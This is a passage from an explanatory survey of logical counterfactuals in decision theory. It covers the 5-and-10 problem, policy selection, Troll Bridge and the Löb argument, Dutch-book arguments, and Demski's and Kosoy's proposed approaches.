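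In the plain 5-and-10 problem, A′ takes the $10 and gets $10, and nothing else in the world has to change. This also deals with Demski's rich worlds, because A′ is in the actual world. But another commenter pointed out that if something caused the agent to have its code, different code needs a different cause, and a local edit does not supply one. Taylor had also told Demski that inserting special cases into the code was a "stupid" way to evaluate a counterfactual and could be punished in Troll Bridge. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, someone also has to decide whether to edit both copies. If only one copy changes, the agent reasons as CDT does and defects.

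A third commenter preferred to handle counterfactuals by removing facts from those given to a reasoning program. Suppose a vase of water has broken, and one asks whether the floor would otherwise have stayed dry. The commenter would remove the fact that the vase is broken, along with anything that implies it, and then reason normally. The alternative is to add "the vase is not broken" to everything already known and look for a logic that can cope with the contradiction. Different removals can give different answers, but the commenter was content to let the designer choose what to remove. In the 5-and-10 problem, one would have to remove the text of the agent's program as well as "I take the $5", because the agent could derive that fact again from the text.

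In policy-dependent source code, the robot drops the fact that its code is A before it considers Y. This is a case of removing facts first, although the commenter thought Taylor was trying to reason with contradictory facts.

Chris Leong's *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019) had already proposed a more thorough edit. Leong argues that ordinary causal counterfactuals are inconsistent because they describe someone who, until the moment of decision, is the kind of person who defects, and who then inexplicably cooperates. A consistent counterfactual would also change the past, so that the person had been a cooperator all along.

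The shortcut usually gives the same answer with less work, but it fails in Newcomb's problem. There, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box alone and leave a second box containing $1,000. The prediction depends on what the agent was like earlier, so one cannot change the choice without also changing the prediction. Functional decision theory changes both by supposing that a function returns something it does not return. Leong would instead replace the function, everywhere it occurs, with a similar one that does return the other output. Leong has not said what makes two functions similar enough.

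If the agent knows exactly what it is, only one choice is consistent with its knowledge, so it has to forget something before it can compare its options. In the 5-and-10 problem, Leong's agent forgets everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability p and the $10 otherwise. Its expected payoff is 5p + 10(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0, so it takes the $10 without any exploration. Leong regards the chicken rule as a trick that lets an agent act as though it had forgotten.

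It can be harder to decide what to forget when the million is in a transparent box and the agent can see it. Only an agent that takes one box ever sees the million, so Leong would erase that observation along with the agent's knowledge of its decision. The predictor still has to know what an agent that takes both boxes would do on seeing the million, although no such agent ever sees it. Leong answers that the predictor simulates the agent's response to an input that describes this situation. A program can respond to such an input even if the situation is impossible.

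In the discussion under *$1000 USD Prize Circular Dependency of Counterfactuals*, a participant who agreed with Taylor's criticisms called policy-dependent source code "potentially promising", but asked how to justify it. The same question applies to A′ and to Leong's erasures. Both give the right answer in the 5-and-10 problem, but someone outside the problem, who can already see that the $10 is better, chose what to edit or erase.

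### Choosing a policy early

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski described a way for the agent to do this itself. The agent makes its main choice early in its thinking, when it knows less, instead of erasing what it knows.

The agent uses a logical inductor, the market of betting programs described earlier. It first runs the market for f(n) steps, where f(n) is much smaller than n, such as log n (about 14 when n is a million). Using its beliefs at that point, the agent estimates how well it would do if it chose each policy on a list, and picks the one with the highest estimate. Each policy is a program that takes the state of the market after n steps and returns an action. The agent then runs the market to step n and takes the action the policy returns, so the early choice determines how it uses what it learns later. It sometimes explores by choosing a policy in a way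 that the early market cannot predict.

Demski chose this design because counterfactuals seemed almost impossible to define from inside a problem, where the agent cannot see itself as an outside observer would. He wrote that attempts to save CDT with better counterfactuals "feel fake", because a theorist can put whatever the agent ought to think into the counterfactuals and hope to define them later. But early in its thinking, an agent is still uncertain about itself, so its ordinary conditional probabilities behave much as counterfactuals should. Different stages of thinking give different answers, and Demski does not think any one of them is correct.

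The method solves the 5-and-10 problem mainly because the agent explores and so learns what taking the $10 pays. The early choice contributes little to the solution, and exploring carries the same risks as in Garrabrant's market.

The early choice matters more in problems where an agent does worse because of what it knows. One is a version of counterfactual mugging that replaces the coin with a mathematical fact. If the fact is too hard to work out in f(n) steps, the agent chooses to pay. Another is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that has less computing power than the agent. The agent could work out what the predictor has done and then take both boxes, but the predictor would expect this. If the predictor can follow the short computation that selects the policy, the agent's best policy is to take one box.

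Demski also considers a blackmailer who can predict both the agent and a rare disaster. The blackmailer demands money by letter only if exactly one of two things is true: the disaster will happen, or the agent will pay on receiving the letter. An agent that has read the letter may take paying as evidence that there will be no disaster. Before reading the letter, the agent can see that its policy has no effect on the disaster, and it chooses not to pay.

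The result is less certain in a problem where a creator builds an agent only if it will predictably plant flowers. Planting them leaves the agent worse off, but not existing would be worse still. The agent chooses to plant them if it doesn't yet know whether it exists, but it may already have worked that out from its senses or its axioms. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Demski offered only a plausible guess, that each agent would cooperate slightly more often than it expects the other to. He was fairly sure that the method fails in Troll Bridge, because as long as f(n) keeps growing, the early stage will eventually find the argument against crossing.

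### How much to ignore

Demski called policy selection "just a dirty trick" that gives no insight. It works only if the agent chooses after its beliefs have become sensible but before it learns information it would do better to ignore. The method has no rule for choosing how fast f should grow. If f grows more slowly, the agent pays in more versions of the mugging, but it relies on cruder beliefs and takes longer to reach good policies.

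A later commenter argued that this problem has no general solution. An agent may choose too early, with too little information, or too late, with too much. It can't know which information it should have ignored without first thinking about it, unless it happens to start with the right beliefs. Adding more stages between the early choice and the action would not remove the trade-off.

A discussion with Demski raised a further doubt about whether a predictor can even ask what an agent would do if mathematics were different. Suppose a mugging depends on a distant binary digit of some constant. The traders in a logical inductor may compute that digit in countless ways, including encrypted methods and sampling. To make the agent believe in a different digit, the predictor would have to falsify more and more of mathematics. If the predictor changes only the obvious calculations, the agent's reward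 depends on how the agent calculates as well as on what it does. On this argument, such a problem is unfair because there are no worlds with different mathematics.

A commenter answered with a version in which nobody has to suppose that a mathematical fact is false. At first, no one can compute the digit. The predictor estimates how likely the agent is to pay $1 if the digit is odd, and uses that probability as the agent's chance of getting $10 if the digit is even. Later, everyone can compute the digit. If odd and even are equally likely at the start, an agent that is sure to pay expects $4.50, and one that is sure to refuse expects nothing. So an agent can still have a reason to ignore a mathematical fact.

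The same discussion produced the advice that an agent should learn everything the predictor will hold fixed before choosing its policy. This helps only if the agent knows what the predictor will hold fixed. Suppose an agent gets $2 if a bit is 1, provided that it would pay $1 if the bit were 0, and it can first look at a clue that matches the bit three times out of four. Always paying is worth $0.50. Paying only when the clue is 1 is worth about $0.63, as long as the clue stays the same in the case the predictor imagines.

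### Advice and design

Demski's later essay *Coherent Care* separates two questions that a decision theory might answer: what an agent should do now, given its beliefs (advice), and which decision procedure does best when put into a problem (design). Demski thinks the design question gives a better account of what a decision problem is. He defines a decision problem as a function that takes a whole decision procedure and returns a result. The function can use what the procedure would do in several situations, including ones that never occur, but it cannot use the procedure's code.

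On this definition, the 5-and-10 problem is easy, because a procedure that takes the $10 gets $10 and one that takes the $5 gets $5. Taylor's second alternative and Leong's erasures compare agents with different programs, so they answer this design question. But the agent in the original puzzle already has a program and may know what that program returns. It needs advice about what it would get by taking the other bill. Policy selection is meant to let the agent answer the design question for itself, early enough that choosing either bill still seems possible.

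Demski thinks an agent is a collection of decisions with shared purposes, and that good advice should not set those decisions against each other. He therefore disagrees that updateless theories and ordinary EDT or CDT simply answer different questions. Taylor's nonrealist has this conflict between decisions in counterfactual mugging, because it wants to be an agent that pays but stops wanting this once it sees heads.

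The design approach still needs someone to supply the beliefs from which an updateless agent chooses its policy. Demski considers this a drawback, and asks which mathematical truths those beliefs should include. Even with accurate beliefs, an EDT agent that never takes an action to which it assigns probability zero can be stuck with the $5, like the agent in the Jeffrey–Bolker framework. Demski considers this a defect in that version of EDT. One repair he favours is a "trembling hand", which gives every action at least a small probability.

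## Demski's view that counterfactuals are subjective beliefs under constraints

A trembling hand is a form of exploration, and both exploration and the chicken rule can lead a logical agent to make mistakes. The best-known demonstration is the Troll Bridge problem. Sam Eisenstat produced the results, and Demski wrote them up in *Troll Bridge* (2019).

An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, and otherwise does nothing. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying put is worth 0, and getting blown up is worth −10. In the simplest version, the agent reasons with Peano arithmetic, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.

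The agent uses the repaired design that works in the 5-and-10 problem. It takes the action with the highest proved payoff, and it stays put unless it can prove that crossing has a higher payoff. Let C be the sentence "if I cross, I get −10".

1. Suppose arithmetic proves C.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. It must then have found a proof that crossing pays 10.
3. Arithmetic has now proved that crossing pays both −10 and 10, so it proves that the agent doesn't cross. But it can also verify that the agent's search succeeded, so it proves that the agent does cross. Arithmetic is therefore inconsistent.
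4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if C is provable, C is true. Arithmetic can carry out this reasoning for itself.
6. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves C.
7. The agent finds the proof and stays put.

Staying put is reasonable for an agent that acts only on proofs. It can't prove that arithmetic is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe. Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up, as if crossing it could make arithmetic inconsistent.

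### Why the agent won't take a tiny risk

An agent that uses probabilities should be able to weigh the danger of crossing. Demski's version is certain of anything provable and takes the action with the higher expected payoff, or stays put if there is a tie. A chicken rule also makes it cross if it gives crossing a probability of zero. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule.

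Suppose again that C is provable and that the agent crosses. Since the agent is certain of C, it expects −10 from crossing, which is worse than the 0 from staying put. It must therefore have crossed because of the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge. This shows that if C is provable, then C is true. By Löb's theorem, C is therefore provable, and the agent stays put.

The argument works however small the loss from the explosion is, even 0.000001, because crossing only has to look worse than staying put. If the agent thought there was a 99 per cent chance of crossing for a good reason, crossing ought to be worth about 9.9. But the proof makes the agent certain of the loss, so it doesn't weigh the chance of a loss against the chance of a gain.

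The agent never uses the chicken rule in this problem as long as its logic is consistent, but the argument works because the rule is in the agent's program. Removing the rule would bring back the spurious proofs of the 5-and-10 problem, and Demski calls this a "catch-22". Exploration has the same weakness, because the troll can count a random crossing as crossing for a bad reason. Demski reports, without giving the proof, that an exploring agent based on a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each round, and then find the argument and stop crossing.

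One possible way out is to weaken the link between proof and belief by modifying the logical inductor to limit how much its traders can bet on sentences already proved. A proof of C then no longer guarantees belief in C, and the agent seems able to keep crossing if the starting traders are suitable. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski found this kind of approach interesting but unprincipled, since there are general reasons for beliefs to follow proofs closely and no independent reason to make an exception here.

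The work on that inductor also casts doubt on Garrabrant's rich trader. In an ordinary logical inductor, even a poor trader can bet almost without limit on a proved sentence, so a proof that the $10 pays $10 would let a poor trader outbid the rich one. The designer of the modified inductor still suspected that the order in which proofs appear could lead an ordinary inductor to take either bill.

Some readers defended the agent that doesn't cross. If it crosses, they argued, it must have proved that crossing is safe, and therefore that its own logic is consistent, which only an inconsistent system can prove. Demski answered that a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate shouldn't reject it on the grounds that only poor players sacrifice queens and a poor player would botch the rest. He later conceded that a player can sensibly expect more mistakes after a move that is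 usually a sign of a bad day. The reasoning goes wrong when the move looks bad only because of the mistakes expected to follow it. Demski allowed that the agent that uses only proofs might be reasoning sensibly, but he thought the agent that uses probabilities was plainly reasoning in a circle.

### Constraints instead of a procedure

Eisenstat took Troll Bridge as an argument for CDT in Demski's broad sense, where an agent's counterfactuals are separate from its conditional probabilities. Such an agent can prove C and still believe that crossing would yield 10. It then crosses, so the argument that it won't cross fails. Demski was sceptical for a long time because nobody could say what the correct counterfactuals were. He gradually realised that Eisenstat didn't think there had to be correct ones.

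Demski compares this to probability. Probability theory doesn't determine how likely rain is, but it does require that the probabilities of rain and no rain add up to 1. People could work out the theory once they stopped asking which beliefs were objectively correct. Demski thinks that many different counterfactual beliefs may likewise be rational, and that the task is to find the few constraints they must obey. He sees a similarity to Taylor's counterfactual nonrealism, but thinks she combines this idea with a separate one, that supposing an action is like learning that one takes it.

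The loosest version of Demski's view, which he calls permissive, has one main constraint. If an agent believes that A would happen if it did B, and it does B, the belief is false unless A happens. Beliefs about actions the agent doesn't take are almost unconstrained. The agent has no chicken rule and no forced exploration. It experiments only when it expects the information to be worth more than what it gives up to get it.

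In the 5-and-10 problem, a permissive agent can accept a proof of "if I take the $10, I get nothing" and still believe that taking the $10 would get it $10. The spurious proof therefore doesn't force it to take the $5. But the theory also allows the agent to believe that taking the $10 would get it nothing. If it believes this and sees no point in experimenting, it takes the $5 and never finds out it was wrong.

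### The Dutch-book argument

Demski rejects the permissive theory because he thinks agents who follow it are open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. His argument applies whenever an agent's counterfactual expectation for an action differs from its expectation conditional on taking that action.

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, shows the difference. Demski uses a small version with a perfect predictor, in which the large box holds $10 or nothing and the small box holds $1. Let p be the agent's probability that it takes only the large box. If the agent considers only physical causes, it treats the contents as already fixed, so it expects 10p dollars from taking one box and 1 + 10p dollars from taking both. Its conditional expectations, however, are $10 given that it takes one box and $1 given that it takes both.

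Suppose p is 0.1, so the agent thinks that taking one box would earn it $1 and taking both would earn it $2. A bookmaker can exploit the agent as follows.

1. Before the choice, the bookmaker offers a bet that counts only if the agent takes one box. The bookmaker then pays the agent whatever it wins above $1, or collects the difference if it wins less.
2. The agent values the bet with its conditional expectations. There is a 0.1 chance that it takes one box, and in that case it wins $10 and the bet pays $9. The bet is worth 90 cents, so the agent happily pays 20 cents for it.
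3. During the choice, the bookmaker offers to buy the bet back for 10 cents. The agent now uses its counterfactual expectations. One box would bring it $1 on average, so the bet would pay nothing on average, and taking both boxes would cancel the bet.
4. The bet looks worthless either way, so the agent sells it and has lost 10 cents for certain.

The bookmaker knows nothing that the agent doesn't know, and can exploit the agent's beliefs about an action only if the agent gives that action some probability just before choosing. In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent that has proved it will take the $5 gives taking the $10 a probability of zero. It won't pay for any bet that depends on taking the $10, so the bookmaker can't exploit even an absurd belief about taking it. Demski accepts this limit, but thinks realistic agents are rarely so certain of what they will do.

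A commenter also pointed out that the loss isn't certain if the agent takes one box only when random exploration forces it to. Such an agent sells the bet back only when it acts as it intends, and in those cases the bet is worthless anyway. When exploration makes the bet valuable, the agent still holds it. Demski replied that CDT is supposed to give good advice to any agent, including one that explores, and that its advice would still be to sell.

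Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a case in which an agent that follows CDT makes a single choice that loses money on average, and a second case that extends this over time into a Dutch book. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a series of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT, but argues that such comparisons show little because one can find a bad case for almost any theory.

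Demski's argument is less exposed to this objection, because it concerns a guaranteed loss that the agent could foresee, not which theory earns more on average. But he had raised a related doubt in *CDT=EDT=UDT* (2019), an essay whose general direction he no longer endorses. He pointed out that the Dutch book exploits a conflict between what an agent wants at different times. EDT has such conflicts too, so the argument may really favour updateless choice.

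### Letting the two expectations differ inside a hypothesis

Demski calls the opposite of the permissive theory the inferential theory. It treats supposing an action as the same as learning that one takes it. An agent with probabilities updates on the action, and an agent that uses proofs adds the action to its axioms. Both agents that refused to cross the bridge work this way. Once either has a proof of C, adding "I cross" to what it knows gives −10, so Demski thinks the inferential theory is probably wrong as well.

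Demski proposes that counterfactual and conditional expectations should agree in fact but may differ inside a supposition. Imagine an agent whose expectations of both kinds are 10 for crossing and 0 for staying put. To run the Löb argument, suppose that C is provable. Inside this supposition, the agent's conditional expectation for crossing falls to −10, but its counterfactual expectation can stay at 10. So the agent crosses because crossing looks good, the troll leaves the bridge alone, and the agent gets 10.

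So a proof of C would not make C true, and Löb's theorem no longer applies. Without the proof, nothing lowers the conditional expectation, and both expectations stay at 10. Since they never actually differ, a bookmaker can't exploit the agent. Demski considers a troll that blows up the bridge whenever the two would differ, but he thinks this troll would just be punishing everyone who doesn't follow EDT. An EDT agent doesn't cross anyway, so nobody could cross safely, and the problem would no longer be a puzzle.

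A commenter doubted that this was enough, because if the agent works out its counterfactuals in a separate logic, a troll could blow up the bridge whenever that logic is inconsistent, and the Löb argument would then apply to that logic. Demski answered that the rules for counterfactuals should be too weak to support the argument. But he agreed that an agent might learn to trust a stronger logic and then become vulnerable.

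The commenter also objected to giving the agent the belief that crossing is worth 10. An agent that firmly believed crossing was worth −10 would cross only for a bad reason, so its belief would be correct too. The same kind of self-fulfilling belief makes the original agent take the $5. Demski's example shows that a rational agent can cross, but the agent needs a way to reach the right belief.

### Why experience may not correct the agent

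Demski hopes for what he calls a restrictive theory, which would add enough constraints to make the two kinds of expectation converge as the agent learns. He uses repeated rounds of the small Newcomb problem to show why they might not converge under the permissive theory.

Suppose the agent uses a logical inductor whose prices mostly follow the physical hypothesis, which predicts a payoff of 10p for taking one box and 1 + 10p for taking both. One trader bets on the logical hypothesis, which predicts 10 for one box and 1 for both. When the agent is almost sure to take both boxes, p is close to 0, so both hypotheses predict about 1 for taking both. Their predictions differ for taking one box, but the agent doesn't do that, so it learns little from the round.

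Now suppose the agent is undecided and p is 0.5. The market values taking one box at 5 and taking both at 6. The trader bets that taking one box will pay more than 5 and that taking both would pay less than 6. The agent takes one box and gets 10, so the trader gains 5 on the first bet.

But p is now 1, because market prices reflect that the agent took one box. The physical hypothesis still controls most prices, and it raises the value of taking both boxes from 6 to 11. The trader loses 5 on that bet, and since the agent did not take both boxes, nothing will ever show that doing so would have paid 1. With equal stakes, this loss cancels the trader's gain from being right about the choice the agent made. If the agent takes both boxes instead, the trader gains 5 on its bet about taking both and loses 5 on its bet about taking one. The physical hypothesis may therefore dominate forever.

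Demski did not prove that this must happen. A commenter suggested that the price of the option not taken might not change, which would let the trader profit, and Demski said he would be glad to be wrong. Eisenstat once defended the permissive agent, which might believe that the predictor fills the large box only when the agent takes one box as an experiment. No experiment could refute that belief, but Demski doesn't think this justifies a learning rule that favours the physical hypothesis in ordinary cases.

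One possible repair is to refund bets about actions the agent doesn't take, so that the trader would keep its gain of 5. Ordinary conditional bets already work this way, but their prices also follow proofs, so a proof of C would make crossing look bad again. Demski would need a contract with the same payouts and refunds whose price doesn't have to follow such a proof. He sketched one and admitted it "sounds like a huge hack". It would probably still need the chicken rule, though he thinks the agent could then also cross for a good reason.

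Refunds alone would not solve the 5-and-10 problem, because they protect the rich trader's absurd bet about the $10. The agent also has to take the $10 sometimes. Demski expects it to do so when its two kinds of expectation disagree, provided it cares enough about the future, because finding out which is right would be valuable. This fails if the agent fears that taking the $10 might do lasting harm.

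Demski wrote in 2021 that he had considered the problem of counterfactuals "mostly settled" for about a year. But he had not constructed the theory, and he later told a reader that he should have put the claim more modestly. He expects the theory to handle the 5-and-10 problem, Newcomb's problem and Troll Bridge if the mathematics works out. Counterfactual mugging would still need an updateless method such as policy selection.

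### Kosoy's learning approach

Vanessa Kosoy thinks a theory of learning can essentially solve the problem of counterfactuals. She objects to starting with an objective description of the universe, such as a program, and trying to derive counterfactuals from it. Her agents instead learn a subjective description that already includes what would follow from each of their policies. She called the approach quasi-Bayesian and later, in work with Alex Appel, infra-Bayesian. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, she claimed the approach basically resolves the paradoxes of decision theory, including Newcomb's problem.

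Kosoy explained in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that the theory is meant for agents whose environment may not match any of their hypotheses exactly. A hypothesis can therefore leave some things open, and the agent judges each policy by the worst case that the hypothesis allows. In the small Newcomb problem, the predictor may have expected one box or both. An early version of the theory gave the agent an infinite reward whenever its choice contradicted the prediction, so those cases could never be the worst. The worst case for either choice is then a correct prediction, which pays $10 for taking one box and $1 for taking both, so the agent takes one box.

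The infinite reward resembles a requirement of Benson-Tilsen's proof-searching agent, which had to test an infinite or highest possible payoff first. A critic called the reward artificial and argued that the agent's behavior only reflects what someone built into it. The critic also said that when the boxes are transparent, the agent takes one box if it sees evidence that it will take one, and both if it sees evidence that it will take both. Kosoy has reportedly found a way to do without the infinite reward.

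In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent of this kind doesn't need to prove anything about its own program. It can learn what each bill pays by taking it, so the Löb argument doesn't apply. Kosoy says the agent can learn reliably if its environment has no traps, meaning mistakes it can't recover from. Garrabrant's exploring agent relied on a similar assumption.

Kosoy asked Demski for a case in which an infra-Bayesian agent would fail because its beliefs didn't follow logic. Demski had none and didn't claim that such an agent would be defective. He thought it might well cross the bridge, since it would eventually discard hypotheses that led it to do badly. But he expected any capable learning agent to reason logically somewhere inside, even if its learning algorithm doesn't explicitly use logic. That reasoning would have to avoid the argument for C, and the agent's designers would not learn from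 its success how it did so. Kosoy suggested studying Troll Bridge with a logical version of her theory, but did not know what the result would be.
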